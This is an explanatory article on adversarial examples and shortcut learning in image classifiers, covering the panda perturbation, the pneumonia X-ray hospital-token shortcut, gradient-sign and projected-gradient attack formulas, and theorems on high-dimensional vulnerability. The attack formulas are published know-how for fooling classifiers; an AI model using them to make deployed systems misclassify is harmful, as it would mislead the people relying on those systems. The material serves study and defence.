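# How small input features cause large errors in neural networks

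## Classifiers, small input changes and two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", an email "spam" or "legitimate", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Many image classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. Such a network can be right about nearly every image in a standard test and still give a confident wrong answer because of a detail that a person would ignore or could not see. These errors are of two kinds. In the first, someone computes a tiny change to an input that changes the network's answer. In the second, the network has come to depend on an incidental detail of its training data, and it errs wherever that detail is missing or misleading.

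### What a classifier computes

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has red, green and blue values at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. This count is the input dimension, and each image is a point in a space with that many axes. The network computes a score for each class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score. The points where the prediction changes form the decision boundary, and an input's distance from that boundary is its margin.

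A feature is any function of the input that the network can use as evidence, whether or not a person could name it. "Has pointed ears" is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of ten thousand pixel values.

Training uses labelled examples and a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. The aim is to find parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) that make the average loss small, usually by gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer calculates how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The computer then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The network can end up using any features that lower the average loss, because the procedure doesn't restrict which ones it uses.

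### A panda and a hospital mark

The best-known example of a computed change comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet correctly classified as a panda and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the pair.

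The other example involves unaltered X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). It reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the National Institutes of Health images, so ranking patients by hospital system alone scored 0.861.

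A separate network, trained to tell the hospitals apart, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from those two systems, partly by detecting a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Zech and colleagues found the token by inspecting this network, not the pneumonia network, so the evidence that the pneumonia network relied on such marks is indirect. It is still good evidence, because the gap between home and outside scores almost disappeared when they trained on samples with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals.

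### Exact definitions

A perturbation is a change added to an input, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, while the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. The two norms can differ greatly. Adding 0.01 to every value of a 150,528-number image gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9. Changing fifteen values from 0 to 1 gives almost the same ℓ2 norm, but an ℓ∞ norm of 1.

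An **adversarial example** is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that the classifier mislabels it while its true class stays the same. The maximum size of the perturbation is usually written ε, and it must be small enough to leave the true class unchanged. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which makes correct classification impossible.

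**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes changes in how common each class is from changes in what the inputs within a class look like.

A **spurious correlation** is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, formalizes the first part of this definition as a difference between the probability of a label given some attribute and the label's overall probability in the training data. Hospital of origin meets this condition, because knowing that an X-ray in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai raises the probability of pneumonia from about 10% to 34%. A shadow on the lung would also meet it, even though it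 is real evidence of pneumonia. A spurious feature differs from a core feature like the shadow in that its distribution within each class changes between training and use.

Other papers define the term by causation. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines a spurious correlation as an association between variables that are not causally related. The two definitions usually pick out the same features, but not always. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which are used to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the condition by looking for the tube might do well at many hospitals but be useless for a patient who has not yet received one.

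A **shortcut** is a decision rule based on a spurious correlation, which works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. It is a property of a particular network, which may use only some of the spurious correlations in the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general idea its current form by grouping under one name problems that earlier researchers had discussed as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. The paper compares shortcut learning to the behaviour of laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

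The term "shortcut learning" still has no settled definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count three, based on failure under distribution shift, lack of a causal link, and fragility under small perturbations. The last would make the panda a case of shortcut learning by definition. That seems a mistake, since it takes experiments to find out whether the two failures share a cause.

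### From a gradient to a perturbation

Two groups showed in 2013 that gradients can produce such errors in neural networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector. Earlier work had covered only linear classifiers and a few others with simple boundaries. Their method changes a file step by step to lower the detector's "malicious" score, and moves it back whenever it exceeds a permitted distance from the original. Because this search can reach regions with no data, where the score means little, they added a term that steers it towards known legitimate files.

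In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the phrase "adversarial examples". Given a picture and a chosen wrong class, they searched for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make a network assign the picture to that class. They succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. In one set, unrelated photographs were all classified as "ostrich" after being altered. The search was slow, but Goodfellow and colleagues published a much faster one-step method a year later.

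That method reverses the roles in training. Training holds the image fixed and asks how the loss depends on the parameters. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives one rate for each input value. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each rate times the corresponding change, and that sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own rate:

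x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class, θ the parameters and L the loss. If the loss changes at rates of 2, −0.5 and 0.1 with respect to three input values, and ε = 0.01, the perturbation is (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01) and the loss rises by about 0.026. To steer the network towards a particular wrong class, the attacker replaces y with that class and subtracts the perturbation term instead of adding it.

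Mądry and colleagues trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A single step with ε = 0.3 (a visible change, since pixel values range from 0 to 1) cut the network's accuracy to 6.4%.

The formula treats the rates as constant over the whole move, which they are not in a real network. The stronger attack therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

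xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is much smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π returns the image to the permitted region. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to exactly ε away. On the digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01, starting from a random point inside the region.

The effect of repeating the step is clearest on a network that they had trained on perturbed inputs, a method called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the network's accuracy was 87.3% on untouched images, 56.1% after the one-step attack and 45.8% after twenty steps. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. To see whether a better search could do more damage, they restarted the attack from 100,000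 random points for each of several images. The final losses were close together, which suggests that gradient methods seldom miss a much worse perturbation nearby, though it cannot rule one out.

### Telling the two failures apart

The panda and the hospital mark differ in three ways: who put the feature there, whether it was in the training data, and whether the errors come from a search or affect a whole group of inputs. Clear cases of the two kinds of error differ in all three ways, but other cases do not.

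An attacker can cause errors by adding a feature that the network already relies on, such as a sticker. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied a public collection of skin images in which coloured calibration patches appear beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They trained a standard network on the collection and then pasted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions, which significantly increased misdiagnoses. An attacker could add patches in the same way without any computation.

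*Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a sticker with a computed design. When the sticker was on a table, a network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) shows that adding one faint pattern to natural images makes a network misclassify most of them.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives two more examples. Pasting a tennis ball into a photograph can make an ImageNet network trained on unmodified data classify the image as "tennis ball". Pasting hats onto training pictures of cats biased the network towards predicting "cat" when a hat appeared on another subject.

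| Case | Who puts the feature in the input? | Was its link to the class in the training data? | Where do the errors fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | An attacker | Not as that pattern | On one image, after a search |
| Hospital mark | Nobody, on purpose | Yes, by accident | On patients whose hospital misleads |
| Patch beside a tumour | An attacker | Yes, by accident | On malignant lesions with a patch |
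| Tennis ball | An attacker | Yes, naturally | On many images, without a search |
| Hat | An attacker | Yes, by design | On many images, without a search |
| "Toaster" sticker | An attacker | Not as that design | On almost any scene, after one search |
| Universal pattern | An attacker | Not as that pattern | On most images, after one search |

The question about training data is the most useful because it concerns the network rather than the person exploiting it. A network that treats a coloured patch as a sign of health has learned a shortcut, even if nobody exploits it. Pasting the patch onto an image is also an attack, but the result is not an adversarial example under a tight ℓ∞ limit, because the patch changes a few pixels by more than the limit allows.

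Whether someone planted a feature deliberately is a poor guide to the kind of error it causes, and is often impossible to see. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted feature from a natural one. The size of the change doesn't separate the two kinds of error either. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) describes imperceptible patterns that attackers add to training images and that then work as shortcuts. Even the panda error may involve a pattern learned in training. Geirhos and colleagues hold that adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the invisible change may alter patterns that did predict the class in training.

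### Why an ordinary test reveals neither

The standard practice is to split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then have the same distribution, including any accidental correlations between features and labels. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A simple network scored well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all distinguish the stars from the moons in the original layout, so testing on that layout can't show which one a network uses.

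A model can score better on an ordinary test by using the wrong rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression in which relying on a spurious feature can reduce the error on data like the training data. The pneumonia network shows the same thing in practice. Its score of 0.931 was on the two hospitals' X-rays combined; it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on those of the National Institutes of Health. Much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) warns that a high average can hide unacceptable accuracy on particular subgroups. Breaking a result down by group can expose a shortcut without any outside data, but only if somebody knows which groups to look at.

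Testing misses adversarial examples for a different reason. Robustness depends on the worst input within ε of each test input, but test accuracy is an average over a random sample, which almost never contains those worst inputs. Adding random noise to the test images does little to find them. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed for the network under attack, reduced accuracy to zero.

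Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises so well could have an error right beside almost every input. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to virtually every test case, much as there is a rational number near every point on a line. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that many tiny changes, each harmless alone, add up.

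## How many weak features add up to one wrong answer

The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues offered is easiest to check on a linear classifier. This multiplies each input value by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the products to get a score:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. Neural networks aren't linear, but this sum is enough to show the effect.

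### Changes that add up and changes that cancel

The gradient of this score with respect to the input is simply the list of weights. An attacker who wants to raise the score in one step therefore moves each of the d input values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds a total of

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, some changes raise the score, others lower it, and they mostly cancel. The score then typically moves by only ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

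When every weight has the same size m, the chosen changes move the score by εmd and the random ones by about εm√d. Their ratio is √d, or about 388 for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. Unequal weights make the ratio smaller. It is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve around zero, and 1 if the classifier uses only one of those values.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction given by the weights, a change that is easy to see, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear classifier, this is the worst possible attack of that size, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

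### Ten thousand weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a small statistical model that shows where such fragile scores might come from. Each case belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1, equally often. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

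With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to 0.01, but leaves the mean at 0.03y. The average is therefore centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so training for accuracy favours the weak ones.

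If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the true class, the mean of their average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier is wrong 99.87% of the time. A shift of 0.06 in any single feature would be very hard to notice against noise of 1. Tsipras and colleagues call such features non-robust because they predict the label on ordinary inputs, but a small perturbation can reverse their correlation with it.

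Combining the features in a cleverer way doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier that is at least 1 − δ accurate on ordinary cases is at most δp/(1 − p) accurate under this attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary cases is at most 19% accurate under attack.

When an input's strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1, the correct label in ordinary data is almost always −1, so a very accurate classifier has to output −1. Under attack, 95% of the +1 cases show this same pattern, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

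The model has this conflict built in, because its only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. Photographs may not have the same conflict, and Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that human vision is a reason to doubt that they do. But the researchers found the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, and adding more of those pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

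The model can also explain transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network also works against another. Two classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data will both rely on the weak features, so the same shift causes errors in both.

### The same shift from a new scanner

Suppose the 10,000 weak features are measurements from a medical scan, y = +1 means that the patient has a disease, and the hospital buys a new scanner that reads 0.06 lower on each measurement. For a sick patient, the expected average falls from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier misses 99.87% of the cases. The calculation is the same as in the attack, although nobody searched for a change that would cause errors.

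The scanner produces a different pattern of errors from an attacker because it shifts every patient the same way, whereas an attacker picks the direction for each case. The average for a healthy patient moves from −0.03 to −0.09, so healthy patients are even more likely to be classified correctly. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, accuracy falls to about 50%, and nearly all the errors are missed disease. An AUROC calculated on the new scanner's images alone would stay the same, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking of patients.

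A scanner can only do this if its offset lines up with the weights. If it raised some readings by 0.06 and lowered others in a pattern unrelated to the weights, the average would typically move by only 0.0006, too little to matter. In high dimension the offset is unlikely to line up with the weights by chance, but we should expect it to if the classifier learned its weights from scanner traces. Suppose that in the training data most sick patients went through scanner A, which adds 0.03 to every reading, and most healthy ones went through scanner B, which subtracts 0.03. The average reading then identifies the scanner almost perfectly but contains nothing about the disease. If a sick patient goes through scanner B, every reading is 0.06 lower than it would have been on scanner A, which is the same shift an attacker would choose. This shortcut is like the hospital differences in the pneumonia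 study, except that it is spread over 10,000 values, so no person could point to it.

### Why random noise rarely changes the answer

In the worked example, an attacker needs to move each weak feature by 0.03 to bring a typical case to the decision boundary. Random changes would have to be about 3, or 100 times as large (√10,000), to move the average that far.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this for classifiers with curved boundaries. Let r be the distance from an input with d dimensions to the nearest point of the boundary. Only about 1/√d of a random step is in the direction of that point, so the step must be about √d · r long to cross the boundary. The result holds if the boundary is nearly flat close to the input.

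Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions. They found that the shortest successful change is then about √(d/m) times r, the minimum when all d directions are available. An attacker with 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only ten times the minimum. They checked this rule on trained image networks with 1,000 images each, and the average distances were within about 10% of the prediction, which suggests that those networks' boundaries are fairly flat at this scale. In a less formal demonstration, they built a perturbation only from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It was invisible in the picture but changed the network's answer to "pineapple".

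Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how often random noise should succeed. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, and the noise is a random point in a ball of radius δ around the input, the probability of crossing is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

This bound falls exponentially as d grows because of concentration of measure, the tendency of random quantities in many dimensions to stay near their typical values. For a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, and noise ten times as long as the shortest attack, the bound is about one in ten million.

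Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked each test image. The attacks succeeded on about 90% of the images, and the researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images. Random perturbations up to twice the length of the attack changed the answer on 0.17% of the vulnerable images, those up to five times the length on 2.57%, and those up to ten times on 40.57%. On ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 values, random perturbations up to ten times the length of the attack changed the answer on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

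These results agree with the theory in direction, but the CIFAR-10 figure for the loudest noise is much higher than the theory predicts. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 tries on a given image would have about one chance in 5,000 of producing even one success. Perhaps the attack often missed the nearest point of the boundary, so ε was smaller than it seemed, or perhaps the boundary curves more than the formula allows.

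Training on images with random noise is a poor defence against attacks for the same reason that testing on such images is a poor check for vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack produced an error rate of 89.4% in a network that classifies digits. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on images altered by the attack lowered it to 17.9%.

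### Whether high dimension is to blame

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model is vulnerable whenever its input has enough dimensions. They argued that the change in the score can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score is also a sum of d terms. If the score grows as fast as the attacker's change to it, adding dimensions doesn't make the model more vulnerable.

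To test whether a higher input dimension makes a classifier easier to fool, researchers enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of pixels by about 50. A linear classifier had the same error rate, 2.7%, at both sizes. The perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of the digits was also the same per pixel and looked just as strong.

They also constructed a high-dimensional problem with no adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's decision boundary, and by then a person can't tell the class either.

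The objection is correct, and a little algebra shows what the linear explanation was missing. The smallest change per input value that brings a linear classifier to its boundary is

ε = |s(x)| / ‖w‖₁

With equal weights, this is the average strength of the features. It is 0.5 in the black-and-white problem and 0.03 in the example with the weak features, although both have about the same number of dimensions. High dimension makes it possible to be accurate with very weak features. To be right 99.87% of the time by averaging, a classifier needs features of strength η = 3/√d, which is 0.3 for a hundred features and 0.003 for a million. A high-dimensional problem with strong features, such as the black-and-white problem, is not fragile.

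Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between classes tilts. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, the variance might be 1 along the direction that separates the classes and one millionth along another. Tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction, from an angle of 9° to 81°, changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, so an ordinary test would barely detect it. But the tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image. If the images don't vary in that direction at all, the boundary can come arbitrarily close to them without changing how any of them is classified.

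This construction works in two dimensions, so a boundary can be dangerously close to the data even without high dimension. But in two dimensions, random noise would easily cross that boundary too. High dimension is needed to explain why random noise doesn't cross a boundary that an attacker can find.

Tilting and weak features also differ in how much accuracy a classifier would lose without them. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features hold real information, so a classifier that stops using them loses accuracy. A tilt along a direction with almost no variation adds almost nothing to accuracy, so removing it should do little harm. Tanay and Griffin found both situations possible in linear classifiers. Strong tilting appeared when they trained with too little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and using a proper amount removed the worst of it. *Bridging Adversarial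 Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also works by undoing the tilt.

### Networks with random weights

Designers often build deep networks from parts that are close to linear because these are easier to train, although the whole network is not a weighted sum. The most common part is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Several groups have studied how such a network behaves before training, when its weights are still random. Mathematicians can analyse this case exactly, and the network's behaviour does not depend on any dataset.

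Suppose a linear score has random weights with variance 1/d, and its input has d values of about 1. The input then has length √d, the weight vector has length about 1, and the score is typically about 1 in size. Moving the input a distance of 1 along the weight vector changes the score by about 1, which is enough to bring a typical score to zero. For a colour image with 150,528 values, that distance is 1/388 of the input's length.

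The gradient is large compared with the score because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The score depends only on the small component of the weight vector that lies along the input, while an attacker can use the whole vector. Extending this argument to a network requires showing that the gradient stays nearly the same throughout the step, or at least doesn't vanish.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for almost any input x with d dimensions, following the gradient in very small steps reverses the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. They argue that enough units stay active along the way to keep the gradient from vanishing.

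Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, 2021) dropped the condition on width almost entirely for two-layer networks and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. When the activation function is smooth, the gradient has length about 1 and changes by only about 1/√d over a step of length 1, so the network is nearly linear on that scale. For ReLU networks, they note that moving forwards or backwards along a single direction produces an adversarial example for nearly every input. This gives a simple model of the universal patterns that fool real networks on most images.

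*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is vastly wider than another. The paper also showed that the result fails if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, because a random network then computes almost the same output for every input, so changing the input can't reverse the output's sign.

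These theorems concern networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Image classifiers are more often convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but the distance it proves isn't the smallest possible, and it doesn't give a method for finding them.

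Daniely and Mehalel closed both gaps in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026). They show that one gradient step with a length of order ‖x‖/√d reverses the answer with a probability of at least 95%. This length is essentially the best possible, because a much shorter step would not reverse a random linear score. Shared weights make the proof harder because a convolutional layer contains far fewer independent random numbers than its size suggests. They handle this by splitting the image into frequencies, which a convolutional layer treats separately, and bounding each one on its own. The result requires a fixed depth, layers that don't widen too much and a smooth activation function, so it doesn't yet cover ReLU.

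### From random weights to trained ones

These theorems are about sensitivity, since an untrained network's answers are neither right nor wrong. They show that a network's structure and the usual scale of its weights can be enough to make it extremely sensitive, without bad data, overfitting or weak features. Daniely and Schacham stress that this holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. But training replaces the random weights with ones that depend on the data and on each other, and none of these theorems proves that the sensitivity remains. Bartlett and colleagues leave that question open.

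Experiments suggest that much of the theory for random weights also holds for trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, with every image scaled to a length of 28. On most of 1,000 test images, they reversed the answer by moving the image no more than a few units. That is farther than the distance of about 1 that the theory gives for random weights, but of the same order of magnitude.

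The most direct evidence comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* by Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018). They first correct Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that the damage grows in proportion to the input dimension, d. The usual starting weights shrink as 1/√d to keep the signals in the network at a steady size, so the damage should grow only as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for nearly all standard designs at the start of training.

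Researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, then trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but even after training, the gradients grew in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and the networks became easier to attack. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually eliminated it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

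Regularisation probably explains why Tanay and Griffin saw no such effect when they enlarged digits. Their linear classifier was regularised enough to learn smooth weights that looked the same at either size, whereas an ordinary network has little to stop it from keeping some of the roughness of its initial weights. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on new ones, and that the gap widened in proportion to √d. Away from its training images, a trained network seems to go back to behaving somewhat like a random one.

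It is less clear how linear trained networks are. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many creases. They were also denser in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but it only rules out the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear around each image. The theorems on random networks don't require exact linearity, since a path can cross hundreds of creases while the gradient hardly changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly for changes of 0.5% of the pixel range. The greater success of many-step attacks indicates that the linear approximation is less reliable for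 larger changes.

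## Theorems about high-dimensional space, and a test of them on images

The arguments so far concern linear classifiers, networks with random weights, and trained networks that behave somewhat like them. In 2018 several groups tried to prove the stronger claim that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. Their proofs assume that the data are spread widely through the space, but later measurements show that photographs are not spread this widely.

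### Concentration on a sphere

Concentration of measure explains why random noise rarely crosses a decision boundary, as described earlier. It also means that, in high dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that fills a sizable fraction of the space.

If one hemisphere of a sphere of radius 1 is painted red, about 55% of the surface is red or within 0.1 of the red part in three dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, more than 99% is. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so with 1,000 coordinates, a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.03. The edge of the hemisphere is where one particular coordinate is zero, so nearly all points are within about 0.1 of that edge.

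Of all the ways to color half the sphere red, coloring a hemisphere leaves the most points far from the red half. This is a classical result called the isoperimetric inequality. If the red half consisted of stripes or scattered spots, even fewer points would be far from it.

Now suppose the red points are the inputs a classifier gets wrong, and they cover only 1% of the sphere. Gathering them into a round cap at one pole keeps them as far as possible from everything else. But most of the sphere's points lie near the equator, and in d dimensions even this cap reaches down to a height of 2.33/√d above it. With 500 dimensions, that height is about 0.10.

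### Two spheres, one inside the other

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) turned this fact into a classification problem. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classes never touch, so a classifier can separate them perfectly by measuring the distance from the centre.

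The theorem has two premises: the data are spread evenly over the sphere, and the model makes some errors. If the model is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√d

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is defined so that a normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. It is 2.33 for a model that is 99% accurate and 4.75 for one that errs once in a million cases, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance to the nearest one. At a constant error rate, the distance for any model shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

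Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It classified 20 million new points without error. They then attacked it, keeping each perturbed point on its own sphere so that its true class could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

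They also trained 60 networks of three different designs and compared each network's error rate with the distance to its nearest errors. These errors were nearly as far away as the theorem allows, so the networks' boundaries were about as good as their error rates permitted. The attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some.

One of the three designs always has an ellipsoid as its boundary, described by 500 numbers. The network makes no errors if every number lies between 0.59 and 1, so we can check exactly whether it is perfect. With unlimited training data, all 500 numbers were in range and the network had no adversarial examples, despite the high dimension. With a million training points, most of the numbers were out of range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion because the effects of the wrong numbers cancel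 on a typical input. An attacker can still cause an error by choosing a direction in which they don't cancel.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training it. The average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples came back within 1,000 steps. In this problem, geometry explains why rare errors are close to most inputs, but not why the errors exist. They exist here because the training procedure optimizes average performance.

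On the spheres, the only way to move a network's errors farther away is to make fewer of them, but this isn't true for handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues found a region of the input space that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits as a whole. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its nearest errors were about 5.0 away.

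### How close the errors have to be on real images

The argument about spheres extends to any distribution of data. If a classifier has an error rate of at least α, its errors form a region that contains at least a share α of the data. The share of data within ε of an error is therefore at least the smallest share that lies within ε of any such region. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a method for estimating this lower limit from samples.

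On CIFAR-10, with an error rate of about 5% and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), 18.1% of the images were inside or within reach of the best region they found. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among regions with a flat boundary and reduced this to 6.3%. The geometry of these images therefore allows a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time to withstand attack on almost all the rest. There may be no training method that can find that classifier, but its existence means that concentration of measure can't be the main reason actual networks fail.

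Zhang and Evans (2021) object in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that these estimates ignore the labels. If the data form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class, the region with the fewest neighbours is the far tail of one cluster, where classification is easiest. Real classifiers make their errors between the clusters, in a region with many more neighbours.

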